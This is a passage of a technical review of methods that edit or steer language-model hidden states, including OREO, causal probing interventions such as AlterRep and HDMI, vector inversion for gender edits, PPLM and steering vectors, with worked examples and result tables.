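No one appears to have published a replication of OREO or used it as a baseline, although its code and model are public. All the results come from the original team, which tested one small model on two attributes, using single English sentences. The team reports one score per system and doesn't indicate how much it would vary if they fine-tuned RoBERTa again.

Son and colleagues reuse OREO's span score to find the words that make a text toxic or contradictory. In one version, a large language model rewrites the marked words. In the other, a masked model proposes replacements, and small scoring models rank them by fluency and by how well they meet the requirement. When a text had to be both non-toxic and consistent, the second version succeeded over 20 percentage points more often than a large language model that edited without marked words. This agrees with OREO's ablation,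 in which finding the right place to edit mattered most.

Kim and colleagues cite OREO but compare their system mainly with an earlier, similar one. Like OREO, their system repeatedly finds and revises spans, but it learns from paired sentences and labels each span with the reason for the edit, such as clarity or style. Both teams report BLEU for formality, but on different test sets, so the scores can't be compared directly.

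Masked models are still used for rewriting. In *SENSESHIFT*, Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ModernBERT to replace a sentence in a story or review with one of a chosen sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They put a sentiment token before each sentence during training and change that token to steer the model, so they need no gradient at inference. Their system followed the requested sentiment more closely than much larger left-to-right models controlled with prompts, fine-tuning or activation steering. They did not test OREO, and their task is easier in one respect, because the model masks the whole sentence and writes a new one that has to fit the surrounding text but does not have to keep the old sentence's meaning.

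## Whether an edited hidden state changes what the model predicts

OREO works only if the features that raise the attribute head's probability also influence which words the LM head chooses. Li and colleagues assume that pre-training and fine-tuning give RoBERTa such shared features, and their ablation supports this for formality. But that result is an average for one attribute, so it doesn't show how often an edit fails to change the predicted words, or what else it changes when it succeeds. Researchers who edit hidden states to study language models have investigated both questions, mostly on grammar.

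### How an edit can miss the words

In the earlier two-dimensional example, a step of length 1.6 moved the state by (0.96, 1.28) and raised the probability of "formal" from 0.018 to 0.982. Suppose that the LM head uses the same state. It has a weight vector for each word, and the log-odds of "excellent" against "dope" are d·h, where d is the weight vector of "excellent" minus that of "dope". The step changes these log-odds by

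d · (0.96, 1.28) = λ ‖d‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between d and the attribute head's weights, w = (3, 4). Here are four possible values of d, all with length 5:

| d | cos θ | Change in the log-odds of "excellent" against "dope" |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | +8 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | +4.8 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | −8 |

With d = (4, −3), the attribute head gives a probability close to 1 that the text is formal, but the relative probabilities of the two words don't change. A longer step in this direction wouldn't change them either. With d = (−3, −4), the step makes the slang word more likely.

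Two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.04, so if nothing connected the two heads, a step would have very little effect on the predicted words. The connection is also less direct in OREO than in this example, because the moved states belong to the surrounding words and affect the gap through attention. To change the prediction, the shift has to lie along features that attention passes on and the LM head uses.

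A classifier can easily rely on features that have little bearing on which words the model predicts. A missing full stop is good evidence that a sentence is informal, but it has little bearing on which adjective should replace "dope". If the attribute head relied on punctuation, the gradient step could raise the formality score without changing the adjective.

Joint fine-tuning makes OREO's two training tasks more likely to share features, but the model could still become good at both while using separate features for each.

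### Editing grammatical structure in BERT

Tucker and colleagues investigated whether the rest of a model uses the same features as a probe. They worked with BERT-large, which has 24 layers, and trained probes on 5,000 parsed sentences. A linear distance probe predicted how many links separate two words in the sentence's grammatical tree, and a linear depth probe predicted how far down the tree each word is. They also trained distance probes with two and three layers. All the probes recovered the structure of new sentences well.

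The researchers built 243 sentences, each with two valid structures, on the pattern of the earlier example, "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", where "were" implies that she saw both. For each sentence, they edited the states of one layer until the probe's predictions matched one of the structures. They then ran the remaining layers and compared the probabilities of singular and plural verbs.

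Edits made with the three-layer distance probe shifted the model's verb predictions in the expected direction. The edit toward the plural structure significantly raised the probability of a plural verb in several layers, including layers 6 to 14. In layers 4 to 21, it raised this probability more than the edit toward the singular structure did. A second set of 60 sentences gave similar results. In "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", the gap takes an adverb such as "immediately" if the vet ran, and a word such as "she" if the dog scratched the vet. Editing toward the structure in which the vet ran made adverbs more likely in layers 4 to 13. The linear distance probe was less effective than the deeper ones.

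Edits made with the depth probe did not consistently change the verbs BERT predicted, although this probe also predicted structure well. BERT's states contain information about depth, but the model apparently does not use it, or does not use it in the form the probe detected.

Tucker and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a BERT fine-tuned to answer questions. In one of the 336 test items, "smart women and rich men who were desperate" bribe a judge, and the model is asked who was desperate. The answer can include the women or only the men, depending on the sentence's structure. The trees reconstructed by the probes confirmed that the edits gave the states the intended structure, but the answers barely changed. They depended more on which layer was edited than on which structure the edit introduced. Tucker and colleagues suggest that this model may not have learned to use the structure,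 and they cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning on a specific task can make a model's representations less like those of people. OREO also relies on a fine-tuned model, though that model was still trained to fill masks during fine-tuning.

Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, object that Tucker and colleagues put no limit on the size of their edits, so the edits could damage the states indiscriminately. The concern about side effects is fair, but indiscriminate damage does not easily explain the main result, because it would not push the verbs toward the plural for one structure and the singular for the other.

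### Moving states across a linear boundary

AlterRep changes a state only along a few chosen directions. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, used it to study relative clauses, such as "the officers love" in "The skater the officers love is happy". The method has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to separate the hidden states of words inside a relative clause from those of words outside one.
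2. Remove the classifier's direction from all the states and train another classifier on what remains. Repeat this until there are eight directions, all at right angles to each other.
3. Split the state h into its components along these directions and a remainder h_N.
4. Place each component on the desired side of its classifier's boundary, multiply its length by α, and add the remainder back unchanged.

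If each direction w_i has length 1, the state that encodes "inside the clause" is

h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |w_i·h| w_i

and the state for "outside" has a minus sign in place of the plus. The researchers set α to 4.

If the only direction is (1, 0), moving the state (−0.5, 2) to the positive side gives (2, 2). A state of (0.5, 2), which is already on that side, also moves to (2, 2). Unlike OREO's step, which always has the same length, the size of this edit depends on the starting point, so a state of (−0.01, 2) only moves to (0.04, 2).

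In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb is outside the relative clause and should agree with "skater". If the hidden state at the gap wrongly encodes that the verb is inside the clause, a model that follows English grammar should be more likely to choose "are", which agrees with "officers". The sentences used to find the eight directions were all in the past tense, so that the directions would not just capture whether a verb was singular or plural.

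In BERT-base, the edit changed the model's predictions when applied to the middle layers (5 to 8 of 12). The probability of the wrong verb was about 8% before the edit and rose by up to 14 percentage points. The opposite edit lowered it by at most 2 points, but it was already low. In sentences where BERT had preferred the wrong verb, the opposite edit lowered its probability by up to 16 points. Edits along random directions caused only small changes with no clear pattern. The edit also made no significant difference when both nouns had the same grammatical number or the sentence had no relative clause.

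Even the strongest edit left the correct verb with a probability of roughly 78%, although all eight classifiers necessarily give the new answer after the edit. The probability may have stayed high because BERT also encodes the clause boundary in a nonlinear form, which AlterRep doesn't change. It may also be that the later layers can recover the boundary from the other words, since the edit changed only the state at the gap. OREO shifts all the surrounding states and holds them fixed, which should make this recovery harder.

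The classifiers could detect relative clauses in the states of any layer, but only edits to the middle layers changed the verbs as grammar predicts. OREO's attribute head uses every layer, so some of the movement that λ allows may occur in layers where it has little effect on the predicted words. Li and colleagues did not test which layers matter for formality, and these may differ from the layers that matter for grammar.

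### Completeness and selectivity

An edit can also change the predicted words by damaging a property other than its target. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both the intended change and the damage with validation probes, which are classifiers trained separately from the ones that guide the edit. One probe predicts the property that should change, and another predicts a property that should stay the same.

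Completeness is

C = 1 − TV(after, intended)

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For a property with two values, C is simply the probability that the first validation probe gives to the intended value. Selectivity is

S = 1 − TV(after, before) / m

where the probabilities come from the second probe, and m is the largest change possible from the starting probabilities. The overall score, called reliability, is the harmonic mean:

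R = 2CS / (C + S)

Suppose an edit is meant to make the subject of a sentence plural, and the first probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9. The second probe's probability that another noun is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.5, a change of 0.3 out of a possible 0.8. Then C = 0.9, selectivity is S = 1 − 0.3/0.8 = 0.625, and reliability is R ≈ 0.74. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its reliability is close to zero because it leaves the target unchanged.

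Canby and colleagues tested BERT on sentences from Wikipedia, with gaps like the one in "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The edits were meant to change the grammatical number encoded for the subject, "boy", but not for "keys". The researchers used 40% of the sentences to train the probes behind the edits, another 40% for the validation probes, and the rest, about 305,000, for testing.

They compared several kinds of edit. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every number in the state by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever lowers a probe's loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes 40 smaller steps of this kind and never lets any number move further than ε from its starting value. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is the procedure that finds AlterRep's directions, but here it deletes the components along them. These are the results for the last layer, with each method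 at its most reliable setting:

| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

The gradient edits made most of the intended changes, but they also disturbed the encoded number of the other noun. Raising ε made the edits more complete but less selective, until the target changed almost perfectly and the side effects were severe. The most reliable value was 0.112. FGSM shifts each of the state's 768 numbers by that amount, so the state moves a distance of 0.112 × √768 ≈ 3.1. If OREO's λ limits the total change, its hidden states together move only 1.6. The two models may have states of different lengths, but the comparison suggests that OREO's edits are gentle and may be incomplete.

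Gradient edits were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. FGSM and PGD had their best balance in layer 4, the best result for any method in any layer. Canby and colleagues think the early and middle layers may encode the property in a nonlinear form, which the gradient methods' multi-layer probes can capture but AlterRep cannot. The gradient edits' reliability in the earlier layers is fairly good news for OREO, since only edits below the last layer can influence its new words. However, OREO's attribute head is linear, so any nonlinearity in its gradient comes from RoBERTa's layers.

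Before any edit, BERT ranked the correct verb above the wrong form in 98.6% of the test sentences. At most settings, AlterRep reversed this ranking almost every time. The gradient edits could do the same, but only when ε was above the value that made them most reliable. At that value they changed fewer verbs, even though FGSM's completeness was already 0.89. An edit can therefore be nearly complete according to a separate probe while many of the predicted words stay the same.

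AlterRep had a much larger effect here than in the relative-clause experiment. Canby and colleagues edited the last layer when they checked the verbs, so no later layer could restore the old information. They also edited the subject's number, which directly determines the verb's form.

Selectivity was measured on only one other property, the number of a nearby noun. That number is closely related to the number of the subject, so it may be unusually hard to leave unchanged. The researchers also kept the natural correlation between the two in the data for the probes that guide the edits, because real training data would contain it. Edits guided by OREO's attribute head could also change a correlated property, such as the topic, if the informal training sentences are more often about dating.

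Davies and colleagues applied similar edits to RoBERTa-base, the model that OREO builds on. They used 14 tasks, each depending on a different relation between words. For example, filling the blank in "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light" depends on the relation between a laser and the kind of thing it is. Editing this relation should change the prediction, while editing any of the other 13 should not. A model would score 1 if it responded only to the relevant relation and 0.07 if it responded to every edit. RoBERTa scored 0.33 and BERT 0.38.

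Davies and colleagues conclude that both models partly rely on irrelevant relations. The result could instead come from their edits, which used FGSM on the last layer with ε = 0.1, close to the setting at which Canby and colleagues found low selectivity in BERT. Either way, edits aimed at one property of RoBERTa's hidden states often changed predictions of words that should have depended on a different one.

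### Following the word scores instead of a classifier

If the classifier and the LM head can disagree, one solution is to remove the classifier. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, do this with Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI). The user names a word to promote and a word to suppress, such as "are" and "is". HDMI then moves the hidden state to increase the margin, which is the score of the first word minus the score of the second. (The scores are the numbers that enter the output layer's softmax.) At the last layer, the gradient of the margin is simply

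d = w_are − w_is

the difference between the two words' weight vectors. This is the same d as in the example with "excellent" and "dope", so the angle between the edit and the word choice is zero.

By their theorem, no edit of length at most ε can increase the margin by more than ε‖d‖, which is the increase from moving a distance ε along d. Moving the same distance in the direction that most raises the score of "are" alone increases the margin by only ε‖d‖ cos θ, where θ is now the angle between d and w_are. This can be negative. For example, if w_is pointed the same way as w_are and were twice as long, any edit that raised the score of "are" would raise the score of "is" by twice as much.

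The researchers tested HDMI on the same kind of agreement sentences as Canby and colleagues, but with left-to-right models. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3:

| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| HDMI, promoted word only | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

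HDMI is about as complete as AlterRep and more selective. Its completeness falls by 0.20 if it does not suppress the old word. HDMI also had the highest reliability, 0.89, on Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. But on one set of sentences with a displaced phrase, its reliability on Llama was 0.63, while FGSM's was 0.96.

The gradient baselines may not have used the best settings. Khorasani and colleagues list values of 0.5, 1 and 10 for ε, all well above the 0.112 that worked best for BERT. But Llama's states may have a different scale, so it is hard to tell how much this matters. HDMI itself doesn't limit the size of its edit. It takes 30 steps, and at the last layer the gradient is the same each time, so the steps add up to a single step 30 times as long.

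The scores come from validation probes, and Khorasani and colleagues do not report how often the predicted word changed. HDMI directly targets the scores of the two words, so the probes test whether a state edited to produce "are" also encodes a plural subject, which is the reverse of OREO's problem. According to the probes, the edited states mostly did encode the matching subject number.

HDMI requires the user to specify the words in advance. That is easy for verb agreement, where the alternatives are fixed, but OREO is meant to find a formal replacement for "dope" without being given one. HDMI can also promote one set of words and suppress another, so a user could try lists of formal and informal words. Such lists would not cover informal sentence structure, and a word that is formal in one sentence may not fit in another.

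Khorasani and colleagues developed a version for editing whole texts that looks ahead. The user marks the words to replace and supplies new ones, and the model rewrites the text around them. Because a left-to-right model has to choose the earlier words before it reaches the edit, the method simulates the next few positions, feeding in an average of the word vectors weighted by their predicted probabilities. Unlike a single chosen word, this average lets the gradient flow back from the later edit to the current state. The model generates the actual text with nearly its usual procedure, because feeding it such averages quickly makes the writing incoherent.

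When the user asked for "were" in place of "was" in "Today, he was upset and left the room", the model wrote "Today, we were upset and left the room". In a sentence about a boy who "took his own bag", the user changed "his" to "her". The model made the change and kept "the boy", but continued with "She was very upset". Khorasani and colleagues explain that the gradient can fade before it reaches a word several positions back. They show a few examples and do not measure how often the method succeeds. A masked model can use "were" when it fills a gap at "he", so it does not need to look ahead.

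### Turning an edited vector back into text

OREO, AlterRep and HDMI have the model predict words from edited hidden states. Another approach compresses the whole text into one vector, edits the vector and decodes it into a new text. *Intervention Lens* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024) did this with short biographies, changing the gender of the person described.

They used GTR, a model that averages the last-layer vectors of a text's words into one vector. They edited this vector with MiMiC, which moves the vectors of one group so that their mean and covariance match those of the other group. A trained inversion model then decodes the edited vector into a first draft of the text. A second model compares the draft's vector with the edited one and corrects the text, for up to 20 rounds.

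The edits usually changed the gender of the person described. Human annotators judged 82% of the edited biographies of women to be about men, and 86% of the edited biographies of men to be about women. For edits from female to male, annotators found the original more readable in 71 of 100 comparisons and the edited version more readable in 21. In the other direction, the two versions were about equally readable.

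Avitan and colleagues also report that grammar did not get significantly worse, but their test counts every tie against the original. For edits from female to male, 57 of the 100 comparisons were ties, and the original won 37 of the other 43. Leaving out the ties would show a clear preference for the original.

Many details other than gender also changed. One biography described a lawyer, Barry Wax, whom Super Lawyers selected for 2017 and 2018. In the edited version, "Ms. Wax" was selected in 2016 and practised bankruptcy and family law, which the source does not mention. Some of these errors come from the decoder, which often alters numbers and places even when the vector is unedited. Others come from the edit. When it changed male doctors to female, "Dr." often turned into "Ms", and one paediatrician's certificate from the American Board of Pediatrics became one from an academy of nurse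 practitioners. The edit moved the vector toward the typical biography of a woman in the data, including typical professions.

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) offers a way to separate editing errors from decoding errors. Saillenfest decoded edited vectors for 628 biographies and compared the texts with versions in which simple rules had swapped the gendered words. He also encoded and decoded these rule-based versions without editing their vectors, which shows how well the decoder could do with a perfect vector.

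His own method, MUtE, learns a reversible map from each gender's vectors to a shared distribution in which the genders are indistinguishable. To turn a woman's biography into a man's, it applies the women's map and then the inverse of the men's map. He compared MUtE with two simpler edits. One adds the difference between the average male and female vectors, and the other applies a linear transport map of the same type as MiMiC.

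| Vector given to the decoder | Gendered words that match the target | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based version, unedited | 98% | 78.7 |
| Difference between averages | 46% | 61.0 |
| Linear transport | 65% | 60.5 |
| MUtE | 85% | 32.9 |

The simpler edits often left the text half changed, as in "He received her BA in Mathematics Education". Saillenfest attributes their high overlap with the rule-based version to this, since a text that barely changes will share most of its words with that version. MUtE changed the gender more thoroughly, but it mixed up other facts. The original of the same biography places Mercyhurst College in "Eric, Pennsylvania" and mentions a doctorate from the University of South Carolina. MUtE's version places the college in South Carolina and awards the doctorate at "Eric University in Pennsylvania".

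Saillenfest describes these as deep structural changes that preserve the core meaning. But a full change of gender does not require this much rewriting, since the decoder reached 98% and a BLEU of 78.7 when it received the vector of a correctly edited text. Decoding lowers BLEU by about 21 points, and MUtE's edit lowers it by another 46. He also reports BERTScore, which compares texts using learned word vectors. It falls only from 0.98 to 0.93, so it hardly reflects the invented university.

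Infilling avoids most of this damage because it copies every word outside the masked span from the source. OREO also excludes names from the spans it selects, so it would have left "Mercyhurst College" in place.

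## Steering left-to-right models with gradients and with fixed vectors

Most research on steering hidden states uses left-to-right models such as GPT-2. Some methods compute gradients for every new word, much as OREO does for every edit. Others compute one vector in advance and add it to the hidden states of every text. In the simplest case, the two approaches give exactly the same result.

### PPLM's gradient steps before each word

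A left-to-right model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word. The earlier text influences the next word only through these stored vectors. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, steered a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters by moving them. Their method, PPLM, leaves GPT-2's weights unchanged and goes through four steps before each word:

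1. GPT-2 processes the text so far, and an attribute model computes the log-probability that the text has the target attribute a.
2. Backpropagation gives the gradient of this log-probability with respect to the stored keys and values, and PPLM moves them along it. It repeats this 3 to 10 times.
3. GPT-2 predicts the next word from the moved keys and values.
4. PPLM blends this prediction with the one GPT-2 makes without steering, and draws a word from the blend.

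If H stands for the stored keys and values and ΔH for the total shift, which starts at zero, each gradient step is

ΔH ← ΔH + α ∇log p(a | H + ΔH) / ‖∇log p(a | H + ΔH)‖^γ

Here α is the step size, and γ controls how much the division normalizes the gradient's length. With γ = 1 and one step, this is OREO's update, except that PPLM computes a separate length for each layer.

The simplest attribute model is a list of words about a topic. The attribute's log-probability is the log of the total probability that GPT-2 gives to the listed words as the next word, so the attribute model needs no training. Raising this total also makes related words more likely. In one text steered toward science, GPT-2 wrote "question" and "philosophers" before "laws", the first listed word to appear.

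For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues trained a linear classifier with about a thousand parameters on the average of GPT-2's output vectors. The classifier has to score the text before PPLM has chosen the next word, so PPLM feeds GPT-2 an average of the word vectors, weighted by each word's predicted probability. HDMI later used the same method to look ahead.

### Two guards on fluency

Gradient steps alone would soon push GPT-2 toward text that satisfies the attribute model and makes no sense. PPLM's first guard is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they move apart. If p is GPT-2's normal distribution over the next word and p̃ the steered one, the gradient steps try to raise

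log p(a | H + ΔH) − 0.01 · KL(p̃, p)

The blend in the fourth step is the second guard. It gives each word x the probability

P(x) = p̃(x)^g · p(x)^(1−g) / β

where β makes the probabilities add up to one. Dathathri and colleagues found that values of g from 0.8 to 0.95 worked well. Suppose steering raises a word's probability from 0.001 to 0.2. With g = 0.9, its score before the division by β is 0.2^0.9 × 0.001^0.1 ≈ 0.12. A word to which both distributions give 0.2 keeps its full 0.2, so the blend favours words that already fitted the text.

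PPLM can also write several texts and return the one with the highest attribute score, after discarding repetitive ones.

### How well PPLM works

Dathathri and colleagues compared four versions, with or without gradient steps, and with either one sample or the best of several. For topics, they generated 420 texts per version from 20 opening phrases and seven word lists. For sentiment, they used 15 opening phrases and aimed for very positive or very negative texts. Human annotators judged whether each text had the attribute and rated its fluency from 1 to 5.

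| Version | On topic | Fluency (topic) | Right sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, one sample | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| GPT-2, best of several | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradient steps, one sample | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Gradient steps, best of several | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, almost all of the improvement came from the gradient steps, because GPT-2 rarely writes about religion or space by chance, so there are few good samples to choose from. For sentiment, picking the best unsteered sample gave the right sentiment slightly more often than gradient steps did, and the texts were much more fluent. The sentiment results therefore don't support Dathathri and colleagues' conclusion that moving the stored vectors is more effective than choosing among samples. Combining the two techniques worked best.

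On the sentiment task, adding the gradient steps to a single sample lowered human ratings of fluency from 3.54 to 2.79, but the drop did not show up in perplexity, which stayed at about 42.

PPLM came close to CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained from the start to obey control codes. In direct comparisons, annotators judged 56% of PPLM's texts to be on topic, against 50% for CTRL, while CTRL had the right sentiment more often (76.7% against 70.0%). Dathathri and colleagues also steered GPT-2 away from toxic text. After opening phrases designed to provoke toxicity, the share of toxic texts fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. With three ordinary openings that named ethnic or religious groups, the share fell for two (from 10% to 6% and from 12% to 4%) but rose for the third (from 8% to 10%).

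This takes a lot of computation. A 20-word sentence needs 60 to 200 gradient steps, and taking the best of several samples multiplies that number. OREO takes at most four gradient steps for a whole sentence.

### Open-ended writing and revision

PPLM continues an opening phrase, and any fluent continuation with the right attribute counts as a success. When Dathathri and colleagues steered the opening "The chicken" toward negative sentiment, GPT-2 extended the last word and wrote about "the chickenpox epidemic" and a bad flu season. Such a change of subject would be a serious error in a revision, but PPLM had no source text to preserve. Its two guards keep the output close to what GPT-2 would normally write, but they don't ensure that it stays close to a given sentence. OREO has no such guards, but it copies every word outside the chosen span.

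PPLM and OREO also use different classifiers. PPLM adds a small attribute model to a frozen GPT-2, so a new attribute requires only a word list or the training of one linear layer, while OREO relies on fine-tuning to link the attribute to the new words. PPLM's word lists already provide this link, because their score is a sum of word probabilities and can rise only if the model's prediction changes.

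Gradients can also adjust stored vectors without a target attribute. In *Reconsidering the Past*, Yoshida and Gimpel (2021) used the gradient of the model's prediction error on the text so far, which lowered GPT-2's perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 20.7 to 20.3.

### Building a steering vector

A steering vector replaces all these gradients with one addition. The usual recipe collects texts that have the attribute and texts that don't, runs the model on both sets, averages the hidden states of each set at a chosen layer, and subtracts:

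v = (average for target texts) − (average for contrasting texts)

While the model writes, each hidden state h at that layer becomes

h′ = h + s·v

where s is the strength. If formal texts have an average state of (2, 1) and informal ones (−1, −1), then v = (3, 2), and a strength of 1 moves the average informal state exactly onto the average formal one.

*The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026) traces how steering vectors developed. The first, by Subramani and colleagues, required a separate optimisation for every sentence the model was to produce. Activation Addition, by Turner and colleagues, needs only a pair of opposite prompts, such as "love" and "hate", and uses the difference between their hidden states. Contrastive Activation Addition averages such differences over large sets of positive and negative examples,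 which makes the vector depend less on the wording of any one pair. Style vectors, by Konen and colleagues, need no pairs, much as OREO learns from unpaired formal and informal sentences. Each style vector is the average hidden state for the target style minus the average for all the other styles in a labelled collection.

The choice of hidden states to average turns out to matter a great deal. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, built vectors for 20 targets, including angry answers, answers full of emojis and answers that mention cats. They varied the texts from which they took the hidden states, and whether they used the last token or averaged over all tokens. A steered answer counted as a success if a language model judged that it showed the target behaviour and was still readable. These are the success rates, averaged over three models:

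| Text used to build the vector | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best vectors came from the last token before the answer begins, and the worst came from averaging over answers that already show the behaviour, which is close to how researchers build style vectors. Ye and colleagues explain that the state at the last token before the answer prepares the model to produce the behaviour, whereas later states mostly reflect that it has occurred. Similarly, a probe can easily read a property from a hidden state even when that property has little effect on the predicted words. Each rate is the highest over many layers and strengths, so typical rates would be lower. Only seven of the 20 targets were styles or personas.

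### When a gradient step is a fixed vector

Suppose a linear classifier with two classes, p = σ(w·h), acts directly on the hidden state being steered. The gradient of log p is (1 − p)w, and dividing it by its length cancels the factor 1 − p, the only part that depends on h. A normalised gradient step of size λ therefore turns every h into h + λw/‖w‖, which is the same as adding the steering vector v = w/‖w‖ with strength λ. Taking m steps gives a strength of mλ. Backpropagation at inference is unnecessary here because w is known beforehand.

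This vector need not equal the difference between the averages. If the hidden states of both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear classifier has w = Σ⁻¹v, where v is the difference between the averages. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same class vary widely. If v = (3, 2) and the variances are 1 and 0.5, then w = (3, 4), as in the earlier example. A step of length 1.6 raises the log-odds by 8 along w and by 7.5 along v, but the step along w doesn't necessarily change the text more.

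The gradient's direction starts to depend on the input once any of the conditions fails. With more than two classes, the gradient for target class k is

∇log P_k = Σ_j P_j (w_k − w_j)

where P_j is the current probability of class j. Take the classes formal, neutral and informal, and let w_formal − w_neutral = (1, 0) and w_formal − w_informal = (0, 1). A text with probabilities of 0.9 for neutral and 0.05 for informal has the gradient (0.9, 0.05), while a text with these two probabilities swapped has (0.05, 0.9). The two steps are almost at right angles, because making a neutral text formal requires a different change from making slang formal.

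The gradient also changes direction as h changes if the classifier has a hidden layer, or if it is linear but applied to a later layer than the one we steer. In the second case, the gradient is (1 − p)Jᵀw, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the later state with respect to h. J depends on the text because the attention weights do.

OREO has two classes and a linear head, so its gradients vary only because of the layers between the hidden states and the head. A fixed vector could approximate OREO's shifts if they are similar enough across sentences, but Li and colleagues did not compare OREO with one.

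A method can also keep the direction and adapt the length. *DIAL* (2026) moves a state only as far as it must to cross a threshold τ along a unit direction u:

h′ = h + max(0, τ − u·h) u

In the running example, u = (0.6, 0.8) and the state (−1, −0.25) has a probability of 0.018. It would have to move 0.63 to reach a probability of 0.3, and a state already above 0.3 would stay where it is. This threshold resembles OREO's stopping rule, but it applies to a vector instead of a finished text. The full method then adjusts the length of the resulting vector, and a small network uses the text of an instruction to compute new values of u and τ for every token.

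### The smallest shift that removes the difference

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, gave a theoretical reason for using the plain difference between the averages. They looked for an affine edit (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) that changes only the states of class c, makes their average equal to the average of class c′, and minimizes the expected squared distance between the old and new states. The best edit only adds μ_c′ − μ_c, the difference between the averages, to each state of class c.

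A short argument shows why. Let D be the displacement of a random state of class c. Its average has to be μ_c′ − μ_c, and for any random vector

E‖D‖² = ‖E D‖² + (variance of D)

The first term on the right is fixed, so the total is smallest when the variance is zero, that is, when every state moves by the same amount. Once the averages match, no linear classifier can tell the two classes apart better than chance. A non-linear classifier still may, because the two classes can differ in how their states spread around the average.

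Singh and colleagues therefore also derived MiMiC, the smallest edit that matches both the average and the covariance, which Avitan and colleagues used to change the gender in biographies. Singh and colleagues tested both edits on toxicity, applying them to GPT-2-large's last hidden state whenever it was closer to the toxic average. The model continued 10,000 non-toxic openings 25 times each, and an automatic service scored the results.

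| System | Average toxicity of the worst continuation | Share toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.7 |
| PPLM | 0.38 | 0.24 | 32.6 |
| Difference between averages | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.0 |
| Averages and covariance | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 |

The fixed shift reduced toxicity more than PPLM did, with less harm to fluency and without using gradients. The comparison is indirect because PPLM's scores come from an earlier paper. Those scores are also much weaker than PPLM's results on openings designed to provoke toxicity. Several methods that train additional models did better than both, with scores between 0.21 and 0.24 in the first column.

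The smallest move by squared distance can still change a text's meaning, because squared distance weights all directions equally. A short move may change a fact, while a longer one changes only the tone. If formal texts in the training data are more often about work, the difference between the averages also includes a shift toward work as a topic.

### Steering in many small steps

Zhao et al. (2026), in *ODESteer*, describe steering as motion along a path. A function f gives the direction and speed at each point, and the state follows the differential equation dh/dt = f(h) for a time T. A computer approximates the path with n short steps:

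h ← h + (T/n) f(h)

With one step and a constant f(h) = v, this is ordinary steering with strength T. PPLM's repeated gradient steps fit the same description. *Steering Geometry* (2026), a study of human values in language models, used ODESteer with the time T as the strength.

More steps help only if the steering vector f(h) changes along the path. Suppose f(h) = μ − h, which pulls the state toward the average μ of the target texts, more weakly as the state gets closer. A state that starts at a distance of 1 from μ and moves for T = 2 in one step lands on the far side, again at a distance of 1. Ten steps of 0.2 bring it to a distance of 0.11, close to the exact answer of 0.14. With a constant f, one step and ten steps would end at the same point.

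Zhao et al. base f on the logarithm of the ratio between the densities of positive and negative hidden states. For two normal distributions with the same covariance, this logarithm is linear in h, so its gradient is constant and following it amounts to adding a fixed vector. On tests that don't involve rewriting a text, Zhao et al. report improvements over earlier steering methods of 5.7% for truthfulness, 2.5% for helpfulness and 2.4% for toxicity.

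A neural network can also learn the direction in which to move a hidden state at every point. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains one on hidden states from about 270,000 examples, each with a short description such as "Be helpful". To edit a state, the method follows the path for the source description backward, part of the way toward random noise, then the path for the target description forward. Going further back makes the edit stronger but keeps less of the original state. On a test of traits such as sycophancy, the method scored highest on all three models.

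Following a path takes time at every token. *DIAL* reports that, in one widely used serving program, a path-based method called FLAS reduced the number of tokens per second by about 15%, while DIAL's single step reduced it by 1% to 4%.

### How strength affects clarity

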